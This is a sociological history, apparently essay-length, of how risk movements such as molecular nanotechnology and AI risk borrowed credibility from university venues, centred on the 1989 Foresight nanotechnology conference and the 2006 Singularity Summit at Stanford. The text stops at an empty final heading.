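# How Emerging Risk Movements Use Academic Venues to Build Credibility

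## Why new risk fields seek academic standing

A risk movement is a loose group of people and organisations trying to get a neglected danger taken seriously. Since the mid-twentieth century, several have formed around possible dangers from new science, such as machines that copy themselves, engineered germs, and artificial intelligence beyond human control. Their founding advocates, the people who first warned of the danger, often came from outside the fields with the expertise to assess it. Many of them turned to academic venues, meaning conferences, symposia, university centres, courses and journals that get their standing from universities or scholarly societies.

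New risk fields often lack direct evidence of the harms they warn about. An epidemiologist who warns about measles can count cases, but someone who warns about a catastrophe that has never happened must rely on calculations, analogies with other disasters and arguments about what a technology will one day do. Few listeners can check these. It is easier to find out who the speaker is, what post they hold and who invited them. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studies the authority of science in such situations, after a claim has left the laboratory for the courtroom, the boardroom or the living room. He argues that people there use rough mental maps of what counts as science to decide whom to believe.

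A physics department that lends its hall to a speaker risks its reputation, so outsiders have some reason to treat its consent as evidence of the speaker's credibility. The strength of that evidence depends on what the department reviewed before agreeing, which outsiders seldom know.

### The four fields

Nanotechnology originally meant molecular manufacturing, the use of machines to build products by placing molecules precisely. The American engineer Eric Drexler promoted the idea in the 1980s and also warned that such machines might spread out of control or give their owners overwhelming military power if they could copy themselves.

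Astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, is only partly a risk field. Its main danger is contamination, either of other planets by microbes from Earth or of Earth by something a spacecraft brings back. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned of this soon after the first satellites flew. Most astrobiologists look for life and spend little time on its hazards, but they faced the same difficulty as the risk movements because they had no specimen of extraterrestrial life to show.

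Biosecurity deals with the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous germs. The warnings came largely from insiders. In the 1970s, molecular biologists including Paul Berg worried about their own new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. In the 1990s, public health physicians such as D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, warned of biological terrorism.

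AI risk is the concern that machines more capable than people could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. Around 2000, the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom began to turn the subject into a cause. Neither had a position in computer science at the time.

### Boundary work

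Philosophers long sought a test that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, which counts a theory as scientific only if observation could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists themselves draw the line when they talk to the public. He argued that they pick out some features of science and use them to distinguish themselves from a rival, a practice he called boundary work. He found scientists doing this to expand their authority, exclude rivals and protect their autonomy.

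Gieryn's example of expansion is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British science had little money and competed with the Church and engineers for public respect. Tyndall described science as practical and tied to observable fact when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth having as culture, even if nobody built anything with it, when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science is both practical and theoretical and Tyndall emphasized whichever suited the opponent.

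The case about autonomy comes from 1982, when Reagan administration officials wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that universities produce basic knowledge and that the serious leaks came from other sources, such as equipment sales and espionage. When the subject was funding, the same panel readily told legislators that basic research contributes to technology. Separating the production of knowledge from its use frees scientists from blame for what other people do with their results. Anyone who asks scientists to worry about those uses is therefore challenging a separation that scientists have good reasons to keep.

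Exclusion is the use most relevant to risk movements, and Gieryn's example is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that a trained practitioner could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until about 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that his religious and political ambitions spoiled his judgment, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion because experts would not support him. When the philosopher William Hamilton made measurements that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the cerebellum, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to name one practising anatomist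 who would stake a reputation on phrenology.

The anatomists won, and Gieryn describes how Combe and other phrenologists were largely kept out of academic venues. Combe failed to get the chair of Logic at Edinburgh University. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed discussion of phrenological questions, and Combe could not form a phrenological section within the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychology adopted some phrenological ideas, but Combe himself remained an outsider.

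Phrenology was false, and Hamilton's measurements were a decent reason to doubt it. The concept of boundary work does not distinguish exclusion for good reasons from exclusion for bad ones. Combe compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whom experts had also rejected at first, but anyone who has been rejected can make that comparison.

### Movements within science

While Gieryn mostly studied people defending a boundary, Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied people trying to move one. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Resistance is part of the definition because a programme that nobody opposes doesn't need a movement. These efforts are political in the modest sense that, if they succeed, posts, money and attention go to different people. Frickel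 and Gross offer four propositions about when these movements arise and when they do well.

They argue that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with the mainstream can damage a career, and senior scholars are in the best position to take that risk. If the proposition holds, outsiders with a warning are at a disadvantage. The founding advocates of a risk movement would need to find researchers who have recognised standing in the disciplines it wants to enter and are already dissatisfied with them.

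A movement's success depends on access to resources such as research funding, jobs, publication, prestige and, in some fields, rare equipment or data. People can work out of enthusiasm for a few years, but they have to earn a living, so in the long run a movement needs members in secure academic posts.

A movement also needs places to recruit. Frickel and Gross mean local sites where members can have sustained contact with possible converts, above all departments and laboratories that train graduate students. A conference costs less to run but is a weak site by that standard, since two days of contact are hardly sustained. It is more valuable if it leads to something longer, such as a joint project or a job. Conferences also matter in the theory because junior members can lead a movement by doing the necessary work of organising meetings and editing journals, even while senior members supply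 the prestige.

The last proposition is that members have to frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field. They need to explain where the movement came from and how it differs from its competitors, and to appeal to how listeners see themselves as thinkers. For example, a researcher who takes pride in building things that work may ignore a prediction of catastrophe but still listen to an explanation of how a system fails.

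Some of the people the theory describes have read it. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk organisation, interviewed Frickel for its website and asked who might eventually use such research. Frickel compared the theory to a recipe still in development and thought its most obvious users would be academics who want to change the direction of their field. He also argued that good ideas are necessary but not enough to drive science, and that the winning ones have champions who built networks and alliances.

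The propositions rest on case studies, which Frickel himself said could not establish what holds in general; he wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and decades. The theory also explains how ideas gain acceptance, not whether they are true, so a risk movement could follow all its recommendations and still be wrong about the danger. Frickel's own example of superior organisation was the campaign against climate science, which mobilised early and blocked policy even though the evidence was against it.

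### Three kinds of legitimacy

Different audiences grant standing for different reasons. Organisational researchers usually call it legitimacy, the perception that an activity is proper and worth taking seriously. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides it into three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a dean welcomes a new centre because it brings in grants. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when biologists support a meeting on laboratory safety because they think a responsible profession ought to hold one. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand and, in the strongest case, so familiar that nobody thinks to question it, like a chemistry department in a university.

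A new risk movement is usually weakest in cognitive legitimacy. Its listeners have no category for someone who works on the risks of self-copying machines, but they are familiar with academic conferences, and a movement that holds one gains some of that familiarity. *New academic fields as social movements* (2005) supports this for whole disciplines. In its model, which draws on the histories of radio astronomy, molecular biology, agricultural chemistry and artificial intelligence, an aspiring field has to persuade the academic establishment both by argument and by following the norms, styles and standards of neighbouring established fields.

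*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, reviews two decades of work on the subject. It distinguishes organisations that people accept without thinking from those that people have recently examined and found proper. Below these are organisations whose legitimacy is debated, and then illegitimate ones, which society thinks should reform radically or close. The review treats the debated state as unstable, because evaluators tend to settle on a simple yes or no. A movement that has just had its first hearing at a university is probably in that state, and the hearing may push it either way.

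The same review lists governments, courts, professions, the media, investors, social movements and individuals as sources of legitimacy. These sources may disagree. A university's name may impress a journalist or a donor but not a specialist at the same university, so a claim that a movement "became legitimate" means little unless it specifies who accepted the movement as legitimate.

### Meetings and go-between organisations

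*Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) defines a field-configuring event as a temporary gathering that shapes the development of a profession, technology, market or industry. Such an event brings people of different backgrounds to one place for a few hours or days, with some ceremony and time to talk informally. They exchange information and work out together what is going on. The event also produces social and reputational resources that people can use elsewhere, and a new field probably gains most from these. For example, a person who spoke beside a famous chemist can mention it in a later grant application.

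Lampel and Meyer give the example of the first investment conference on nanotechnology. According to an earlier study by Meyer and colleagues, the conference helped turn a scientific technology into a recognised commercial sector. Investors and scientists who had known little of one another could now see a sector and their own places in it. Lampel and Meyer add that organisers often fail to get the result they planned, and that events sometimes change a field without being designed to.

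An obvious weakness of their concept is that researchers most easily notice the meetings after which something happened. The long series of United Nations climate conferences helps correct this bias. These conferences had far more official authority than any gathering of nanotechnology enthusiasts, yet *On Melting Summits*, a study of the series over time, asks why they produced no meaningful solution. Much of a meeting's effect depends on how organisers structure it and what process it belongs to.

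A movement that wants lasting influence on policy needs something more permanent than a meeting. The political scientist David Guston coined the term "boundary organisation" for an institution that sits between science and politics and answers to both. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) set out three criteria in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. A boundary organisation involves people from both sides and professionals who mediate between them, has separate lines of accountability to each side, and provides a setting in which they can make things that both can use for their own purposes. Scientists, for example, use patents to establish priority, while politicians count them to measure what research has yielded. Their standard example of a boundary organisation is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency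 and the car industry jointly fund to support and review research on air pollution.

Boundary organisations blur the line that scientists draw through boundary work, but *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) presents them as a remedy for that line's instability. If people can redraw the boundary whenever it suits them, politics may start to pass for science or science for politics, and a body that has to satisfy both sides keeps the dispute within limits. In 2000, the workshop meant to explore whether it was plausible that such bodies help useful knowledge reach policymakers, but it did not try to test that hypothesis. Answering to two sides also carries a danger. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had a good reputation for neutrality, but a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

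### The credibility cycle

An idea from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar helps explain why recognition should matter so much to people who care about a danger and not about their careers. They observed a Californian laboratory that studied brain hormones, and noticed that its scientists talked about their work much as investors talk about capital. Latour and Woolgar distinguished credit as reward, such as a prize for past work, from credit as credibility, which enables a scientist to do the next piece of work. They thought credibility explained far more of what they saw.

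Scientists build credibility in a cycle. Recognition helps a scientist win a grant, which pays for the staff and equipment that produce data. The data support an argument, which the scientist publishes in a paper. Colleagues who can use the paper in their own research come to trust its author, who is then better placed to win the next grant. No stage of the cycle is the goal, and a scientist who stops at one, with money but no results or with results that nobody reads, soon runs short of everything else.

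This works well for someone already inside. A newcomer without a record can't get a grant, and without a grant can't produce the data and papers that would build a record. The career of a scientist whom Latour and Woolgar call Dietrich shows how people normally get in. He chose to train in Munich rather than Bern because Munich had more prestige. A senior researcher gave him a subject and backed him for a post. He later won a fellowship, which Latour and Woolgar treat as an advance on work he had not yet done, and moved to the Californian institute, where his association with better-known colleagues brought him attractive offers from Germany. After ten years he had earned little recognition, with no awards and fewer than eight citations a year, but the credibility he had borrowed from his institutions and colleagues let him keep working.

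A risk movement can gain credibility in the same way, though it usually asks for more trust with less to justify it. Suppose a university department agrees to host a meeting. Its name on the invitation reassures a few known scientists, who agree to speak. Their names on the programme attract students, reporters and perhaps a donor, whose money pays a young researcher. The researcher's papers then begin to earn the movement its own recognition. Drexler's circle started at the first step, with the first Foresight conference, and Bostrom started at a later one, with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

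There is some evidence that borrowed credibility helps organisations outside science. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies in which Toronto non-profits with endorsements and ties to other institutions survived at higher rates, though sounder organisations may also find endorsements easier to get. They also cite work on "legitimacy spillover", in which the public judges an unfamiliar international scheme by its feelings about the organisations affiliated with it. *Exploiting Institutional Change* (2004), a history of the early management-consulting industry, describes how founders of a new kind of firm gained legitimacy by drawing on kinds of expertise that clients already respected.

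A new field that relies on a university's reputation still has to earn credibility of its own, which is difficult. The scientists Latour and Woolgar studied described a field that boomed after one exciting experiment. Newcomers rushed in, and for a while some published speculation without experiments. Then attempts to replicate the first result failed, expectations fell, and people left, including the scientist who had started the boom. A field that studies an unprecedented catastrophe is especially vulnerable to this, because only the catastrophe itself would give a conclusive result. Its members have to build credibility on related questions they can answer now, such as how often laboratories have accidents or whether a proposed machine is consistent with chemistry. Until they do, the university whose name is on the programme also risks its reputation if their claims come to look foolish,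 so its scientists have a reason to care who uses that name.

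## Holding a conference under a university's name

A conference at a university usually has a host, which lends its name and premises, and a co-sponsor, which contributes its name, money or organising work. A risk movement's own people can raise the money, choose the speakers and write the programme, while the host department only gives a welcoming speech and is named on the invitation. Two meetings under Stanford University's name, on nanotechnology in 1989 and artificial intelligence in 2006, worked more or less like this.

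### The 1989 nanotechnology conference

Drexler and Christine Peterson, his wife and professional partner, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, in 1986. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book that brought molecular manufacturing to public attention. Enthusiasts soon began holding meetings. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Foresight's history of the organisation, lists symposia at MIT in January 1987 and in Seattle in February 1989. The Seattle meeting was held in a hotel, and its sponsors included a local study group (Cramer, *Report on Nanocon 1*, 1989). Foresight wanted working scientists at its own conference, which it planned to hold at Stanford that October.

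Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, announced the conference on an internet newsgroup in July. Merkle (1989) explained in *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* that attendance was by invitation, with room for about 150 people. Anyone else could write in, and a selection committee would "evaluate your role at the conference". The organisers wanted people who worked in "fields leading to nanotechnology". A chemist could accept without an opinion of Drexler's machines, and the programme would still present the chemist's work as a step towards them.

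Drexler chaired the meeting, and Stanford's Department of Computer Science hosted it. Foresight and the Global Business Network, a consulting firm that helped companies think about the future, co-sponsored it, and the chemical company DuPont gave money. Merkle's July announcement did not mention DuPont's support, which first appears in September, in the Foresight Institute's *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (1989). Two DuPont researchers were already on the July programme.

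Some of these backers had ties to Foresight before the conference. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Global Business Network, was one of Foresight's advisers. Drexler was a visiting scholar in the host department and had taught a course on nanotechnology at Stanford. Merkle's list of speakers gave Drexler's affiliation only as "Stanford University".

Stanford's computer science department was an odd one to vouch for a proposal about chemistry. Drexler discussed this the next year in a magazine debate with the science journalist Simson Garfinkel, which began with Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990). Drexler agreed that chemists and physicists were best placed to criticise his proposals, but thought they tended to focus on what they could already study, while computer scientists thought like engineers about what people could eventually build. That may explain why computer scientists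 liked the idea. It also means that Stanford's name was no evidence that the relevant experts had checked the chemistry.

Ten days before the conference, the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area. The organisers moved most of the sessions to the Garden Court Hotel in Palo Alto, where they had already planned to hold the opening reception. Stanford could no longer provide most of the rooms, but its name remained useful. The chairman of computer science, Nils Nilsson, still welcomed the guests, and the Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, an archived copy of the programme, lists his department as host.

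### Sorting the programme

The seventeen talks in the archived programme, counting Drexler's opening overview, fall into three groups. The starting times in Merkle's July draft show how much of the weekend the organisers meant to give each group.

| Kind of talk | Speakers and subjects | Time in the July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Current research (9) | Ward, self-assembling materials; Foster, imaging and positioning atoms; Handel, protein design; Ponder, molecular modelling; Birge, molecular electronics; Capasso, quantum transistors; Mallon, micromachines; Margolus, limits of computation; Sasabe, work in Japan | 7 hours, before the addition of Sasabe |
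| Drexler's own case (2) | Overview; strategies for molecular systems engineering | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Uses and consequences (6) | Joy, computing; Fahy, medicine; Milbrath, environment; Merkle, risk; Tullock, economics; Kantrowitz, living with fast-growing technology | 2 hours 20 minutes |

*Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), MIT Technology Review's profile of Drexler, places more than half of the 1989 talks under policy, social consequences, computation theory and Drexler's own ideas. The two counts differ only on Margolus's theoretical talk. The total is nine of seventeen if that talk is grouped with the speculation and eight if it is grouped with the research.

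The order of the talks probably mattered as much as the numbers. After Drexler's overview, laboratory scientists had the rest of Saturday's daytime sessions, so a protein chemist would have found the day much like a normal conference. Drexler made his longer case on Sunday morning. After lunch and Sasabe's report from Japan came five talks, one on medicine and four on social effects and dangers. Risk itself got little time. The July draft gave Merkle twenty minutes for "Misapplications", although Drexler had devoted a whole chapter of his book to destructive uses.

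There were also two panels. One asked what major problems people would have to overcome to design and build molecular systems, and the other asked what policy mistakes to avoid in developing and regulating nanotechnology. Both panels started from the assumption that the technology was coming. A chemist on the first panel could have said that Drexler's assembler, a machine for building things molecule by molecule, was impossible, but only by rejecting the panel's question.

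### What Foresight did with the meeting

The Foresight Institute asked attendees to fill in evaluation forms and printed a sample of the answers in its newsletter, *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). Most of the twenty-one answers under "best aspect" praise the speakers, the mix of disciplines or the chance to talk. One attendee wrote, "Legitimized, for me, the field of nanotechnology," which is an unusually direct statement of what a risk movement hopes a conference will do.

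The anonymous comment is weak evidence that the conference had this effect. Foresight chose which comments to print and didn't publish how many forms it received. Respondents had accepted an invitation to the event, so they were probably more sympathetic than the average scientist. The comment could have come from an influential chemist or from an enthusiast who was glad that chemists attended. The seven answers under "worst aspect" concern the meeting rooms, a badly placed screen, the length, the cost, the lack of time for informal discussion and one guest's overeating. Either nobody wrote that the science was doubtful or Foresight left it out.

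The newsletter also quoted three people by name. Michael Ward, a speaker at the meeting, worked for DuPont, which had helped to pay for it. John Chiplin's company, Biosym, had demonstrated its molecular modelling software there. Josef Michl, a chemistry professor at the University of Texas, had no obvious stake in the event, so his comment is the most useful of the three. He praised the chance to meet people in related fields and hear what they had to say, but he did not endorse assemblers in the comment quoted.

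The Foresight Institute's *1989*, a recent anniversary article subtitled "The Conference That Started a Field", attributes the single anonymous comment to "attendees". It also quotes Peter Schwartz, who thought the conference would probably prove a "seminal event". Schwartz was president of the Global Business Network, one of the two co-sponsors. The article also slightly overstates the earthquake's disruption, since it says all the sessions moved to the hotel, while the archived programme puts the Saturday evening talks at Stanford's Faculty Club.

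The printed record probably added more credibility than the quotations. Foresight sold recordings of the talks, and MIT Press published the proceedings in 1992 as *Nanotechnology: Research and Perspectives*, so researchers who wanted to cite molecular manufacturing no longer had to cite a popular book. The editors added an encyclopaedia article by Drexler and the 1959 talk on very small machines by the physicist and Nobel laureate Richard Feynman, which put Drexler's proposals alongside Feynman's in a university press book. Two scientists at the Mayo Foundation reviewed it favourably in the *Biophysical Journal*. David Forrest wrote about nanotechnology conferences for *JOM*, a materials science journal, and his *Third foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology* cites the proceedings like any other source. By 2005 Forrest was a Foresight conference speaker from the Institute for Molecular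 Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, so he was not a detached observer, at least by then.

### The series grows

Foresight held a second research conference in 1991, again by invitation. In 1992 it held a general conference open to students, investors and policymakers. Apple helped sponsor it, and Johnson noted in *Tiny Futures* that most of the scientists from the earlier gatherings also came.

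From 1993 the series gave scientists more practical reasons to attend. That year's proceedings appeared as a special issue of the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*, and a day of tutorials helped newcomers from other fields. Foresight also began awarding a prize named after Feynman. The first went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, for modelling a tool that could remove a hydrogen atom from a surface. The second, in 1995, went to the New York University chemist Nadrian Seeman for building cubes and other shapes out of DNA. According to the Foresight Institute, two of the laboratory scientists who had spoken in 1989, Robert Birge and Tracy Handel, sat on the 1993 prize committee. Frickel and Gross think a movement needs sustained contact, and this continued involvement came closer to it than a weekend conference at a hotel.

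By 1998 the conference could attract eminent people without a university as host. It took place at a hotel in Santa Clara, and the keynote speaker was Steven Chu, a Stanford physicist who had won a Nobel Prize the year before. The US National Science Foundation sponsored a forum alongside it. According to MIT Technology Review, about 300 people registered, including roughly 40 from corporate research groups and more than 120 from universities or government laboratories. Scientists were therefore a large share of the registrants, though up to 140 people came from elsewhere.

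Hutton's *6th Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology* (1999), a short notice of the event in the academic journal *Kybernetes*, shows what Drexler gained from such company. Hutton first described how two medical researchers had used four of a bacterium's genes to work out the motor that turns its tail. He then reported Drexler's forecast that molecular manufacturing would transform medicine, transport and energy, and that a square metre of stick-on solar panel would cost a few pence. Hutton described both in the same way, although the first was an experimental result and the second a prediction about machines that nobody knew how to build.

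Foresight also used the conference to promote itself. In a text written after the September 2001 attacks, the Foresight Institute called it "the premier conference on molecular nanotechnology". The institute's web page for that year's meeting, *The Ninth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology* (2001), listed two university materials scientists, Donald Brenner and Susan Sinnott, at the top. When Foresight advertised its thirteenth conference in 2005, it pointed out that its first had taken place a decade before the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme.

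However, the scientists brought their own subjects, and by the late 1990s much of the programme was about carbon nanotubes, molecular wires and the motors in living cells. Reza Ghadiri, a biochemist at the Scripps Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review approvingly that the talks now emphasised "things you can test". In 2004 Foresight started a separate series. In the institute's *Experts to explore advanced nanotechnology at new conference* (2004), Peterson described the opening meeting as the first conference to focus on molecular machine systems. Molecular machines had been the reason for the 1989 meeting, but Drexler's own institute now thought they needed a new event, at a time when nanotechnology's established scientists were shutting him out of the field.

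### The Singularity Summit

The second Stanford meeting was about the "singularity", a hypothetical time when technology produces intelligence far beyond that of humans and the future becomes very hard to predict. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April 2006 he sent a mailing list the press release for the free one-day event, to be held in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May. Michaelroyames's events listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), gives the seating as about 1,800, twelve times as many places as the 1989 conference had.

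The release, in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as the host. This is an interdisciplinary degree programme on language, information and intelligence, in people and in machines. There were six co-sponsors:

- Clarium Capital Management, the hedge fund of the investor Peter Thiel
- KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil
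- MINE, a San Francisco design studio
- the Singularity Institute
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group that two freshmen had founded in 2004
- United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company

Three of the six had their own people on stage. Kurzweil gave the keynote, Yudkowsky spoke for the Singularity Institute, and Thiel moderated with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. The press release listed Emerson as the first contact, ahead of Todd Davies, the associate director of Symbolic Systems. Davies helped introduce the event and told the press that it would be a public discussion among people who disagreed about whether the singularity was likely or desirable.

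Emerson cared about who got credit for the summit. In early April, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, called the Singularity Institute (SIAI) the "principal driving force" behind the event. The blogger meant this as praise, and thought the institute might copy "the Foresight model" of attracting interest and investment to a field. Emerson wrote to him that the description was "partially accurate", but that "this isn't an SIAI event -- it's a Stanford event". He said Symbolic Systems was organising the summit and his institute was co-sponsoring it.

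A few days later, Emerson told a sceptical reader under the same post that his organisation needed "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy, and so on" before it could hire gifted researchers to study how to make advanced AI safe. His correction strongly suggests that the summit was meant to provide the legitimacy, though he did not say so.

MIRI later gave a different account. Its web page *Singularity Summit* credits MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding what became an annual conference. The page names Stanford as the venue for the first summit but does not mention Symbolic Systems as host. The two accounts can both be true, since a university programme may organise one meeting in a series that other people founded. But in 2006 the organisers were little known and had good reason to put Stanford's name first. By the time MIRI wrote its page, the summit regularly drew more than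 800 people and had been on the cover of *TIME*, so MIRI had more to gain from being credited as the founder.

In 1989, Foresight had filled more than half of its programme with people describing their current research. In 2006, judging by the titles, only one talk was about a working AI system. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, talked about Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a race across the desert. Most of the other speakers were authors, futurists and advocates, including Bostrom, Drexler and Peterson.

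Three days before the event, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Judging from statements on the summit's website, he wrote that Kurzweil seemed pessimistic that regulation could work for AI, Yudkowsky held it in contempt, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether. Bostrom might argue for regulation, but Hibbard knew of nothing he had written in its favour. Hibbard thought James Hughes, a writer on technology and ethics, was the obvious choice and wondered why he was missing. After a correspondent suggested that he submit questions, Hibbard sent in two messages.

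The complaint was reasonable. The organisers had included someone who wanted to ban the technology, which made the programme look balanced, but had left out a moderate position that a government might adopt. Hughes did speak at the 2007 summit, as did two prominent AI researchers, Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks. It is unclear whether Hibbard's message influenced the choice of speakers.

### Did the experts object?

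There is a good case for holding such meetings even if the organisers mainly want prestige, because chemists or AI researchers can find mistakes in a speculative idea that might go unnoticed if only its admirers discussed it. Drexler said that he urged technical audiences to be harshly critical of anything labelled "nanotechnology", starting with his own ideas. If they were, that criticism was a good enough reason to lend the university's name.

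The 1989 conference does not seem to have produced much public criticism of the science. When *Whole Earth Review* ran the debate between Garfinkel and Drexler in the summer of 1990, the editor Kevin Kelly wrote that critiques of the science had been "nonexistent in the public discourse". Foresight's anniversary article mentions that computer scientists argued with chemists at the conference, but not what they argued about. A private argument over dinner would not have helped anyone who wasn't there.

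The magazine did better by publishing a technical dispute between Garfinkel and Drexler. Garfinkel had shown Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists at MIT and elsewhere, and some laughed while others refused to comment. Garfinkel objected that a lone atom sticks to almost anything, so a robot arm could pick one up but would need a lot of energy to release it. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not handle lone atoms but would use specialised tools to bring small reactive groups into position, much as a factory robot uses standard attachments. Garfinkel thought this restated the problem, since in living cells nearly every molecular fragment needs its own purpose-built protein.

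Drexler and Garfinkel got further on a smaller point. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, had told Garfinkel that some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer could not exist. Drexler answered that the ring of atoms in question is unstable because it reacts with other rings of the same kind, and that a machine could hold them apart. He phoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed. Exposure to experts should produce exchanges like this, with a specific objection, an answer and a way to check it. This one happened because Brand, Foresight's own adviser, had invited a skeptic to write an article.

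Later conferences brought in scientists well qualified to object. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist with a Nobel Prize, gave the keynote in 1997 to an audience of 325. By his own account, the talk was about how to make molecular wires. He gave his objection to assemblers afterwards, in a newspaper interview published in Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said an assembler's robotic fingers would be too fat, because they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of what they held. He doubted that "this community fully appreciates the magnitude of that problem". He may well have made the same point to people at the conference, since he said he often talked about it, but he did not make it in his keynote.

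In 1998 Drexler told a lunch audience that there was no real controversy about nanotechnology, and that nobody had yet given him a technical criticism that stood up. MIT Technology Review's reporter saw the audience listen in polite silence and wrote, "No one rises to argue." One researcher said afterwards, "I don't believe in anyone's utopia." The reporter thought that the enthusiasts and the scientists were "floating past each other". The scientists had come to present their own results, and arguing with the host over lunch would have taken time and goodwill without helping anyone's research. An observer could not tell from their silence whether they agreed with Drexler, disagreed or had stopped paying attention.

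The Singularity Summit did better in this respect. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke second and attacked the keynote directly. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist and fellow speaker, recalled in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to rebut Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human minds to computers. In Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger covering the summit thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger found Kurzweil's ideas interesting but couldn't see much "science" in them, so Stanford's name had not been enough to make them credible to at least one listener.

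Thrun knew more than almost anyone there about what AI could do in 2006. According to the same blogger, he said little about the singularity and offered his car as an example of the state of the art. This gave listeners something useful to compare with Kurzweil's forecast that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029, but Thrun didn't make the comparison himself.

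## When established scientists adopt the name and exclude the founders

Between 1986 and 2005, nanotechnology in the United States grew from the subject of a popular book into a government programme that spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Drexler and the Foresight Institute, who had made the word famous, received none of that money. Chemists and physicists adopted the word, redefined it to suit their own work, and later told the public that Drexler's version was fantasy.

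### A study of the takeover

In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, the Finnish management researchers Granqvist and Laurila (2011) examined how this happened by tracing what different groups meant by "nanotechnology" over the two decades. In 2006 they interviewed 16 people, including scientists, officials, lobbyists and members of Drexler's circle, whom they call futurists. They also read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items from the news and opinion pages of the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories.

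They divide the history into three phases. Until the early 1990s, Drexler's picture of self-copying machines dominated press coverage, and the few scientists who had heard of it thought it was science fiction. During the rest of the 1990s, scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" for research on very small structures and borrowed some of the futurists' excitement to win political support. From 2000 the scientists had a national programme to protect, and they pushed the futurists out.

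Granqvist and Laurila found that the indirect effect of popular storytelling mattered more than direct contact between futurists and scientists at conferences and policy meetings. Drexler's books, the novels they inspired and the press coverage of both made the public and the government receptive to nanotechnology, and scientists then made use of that interest. Smalley, the Rice chemist who became Drexler's leading critic, fits this account. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 got him started in the field, and he did not give a keynote at a Foresight conference until 1995.

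If Granqvist and Laurila are right, Foresight's conferences did less for the field than Foresight believed. But the study did not compare the influence of the conferences with that of popular storytelling. News stories are good evidence of the storytelling, but they record little of what scientists learned from informal conversations at conferences. The conferences may also have helped the storytelling, since Granqvist and Laurila think eminent speakers made the futurists more credible to the press.

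Some of the article's dates are wrong, but the errors don't affect its argument. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* came out in 2002, not 2001 as the text says. Foresight's 2001 conference, which drew more than 500 people, is listed under 2002 in a table. Al Gore was still a senator, not vice president, when he chaired a 1992 hearing at which Drexler testified.

Granqvist and Laurila's claim that US public funding for nanotechnology grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005 is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service (2003) calculated that the increase then before Congress would only double the national programme's funding since 2001. For the tenfold figure to be right, funding would have had to grow fivefold in the remaining two years.

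### A definition based on size

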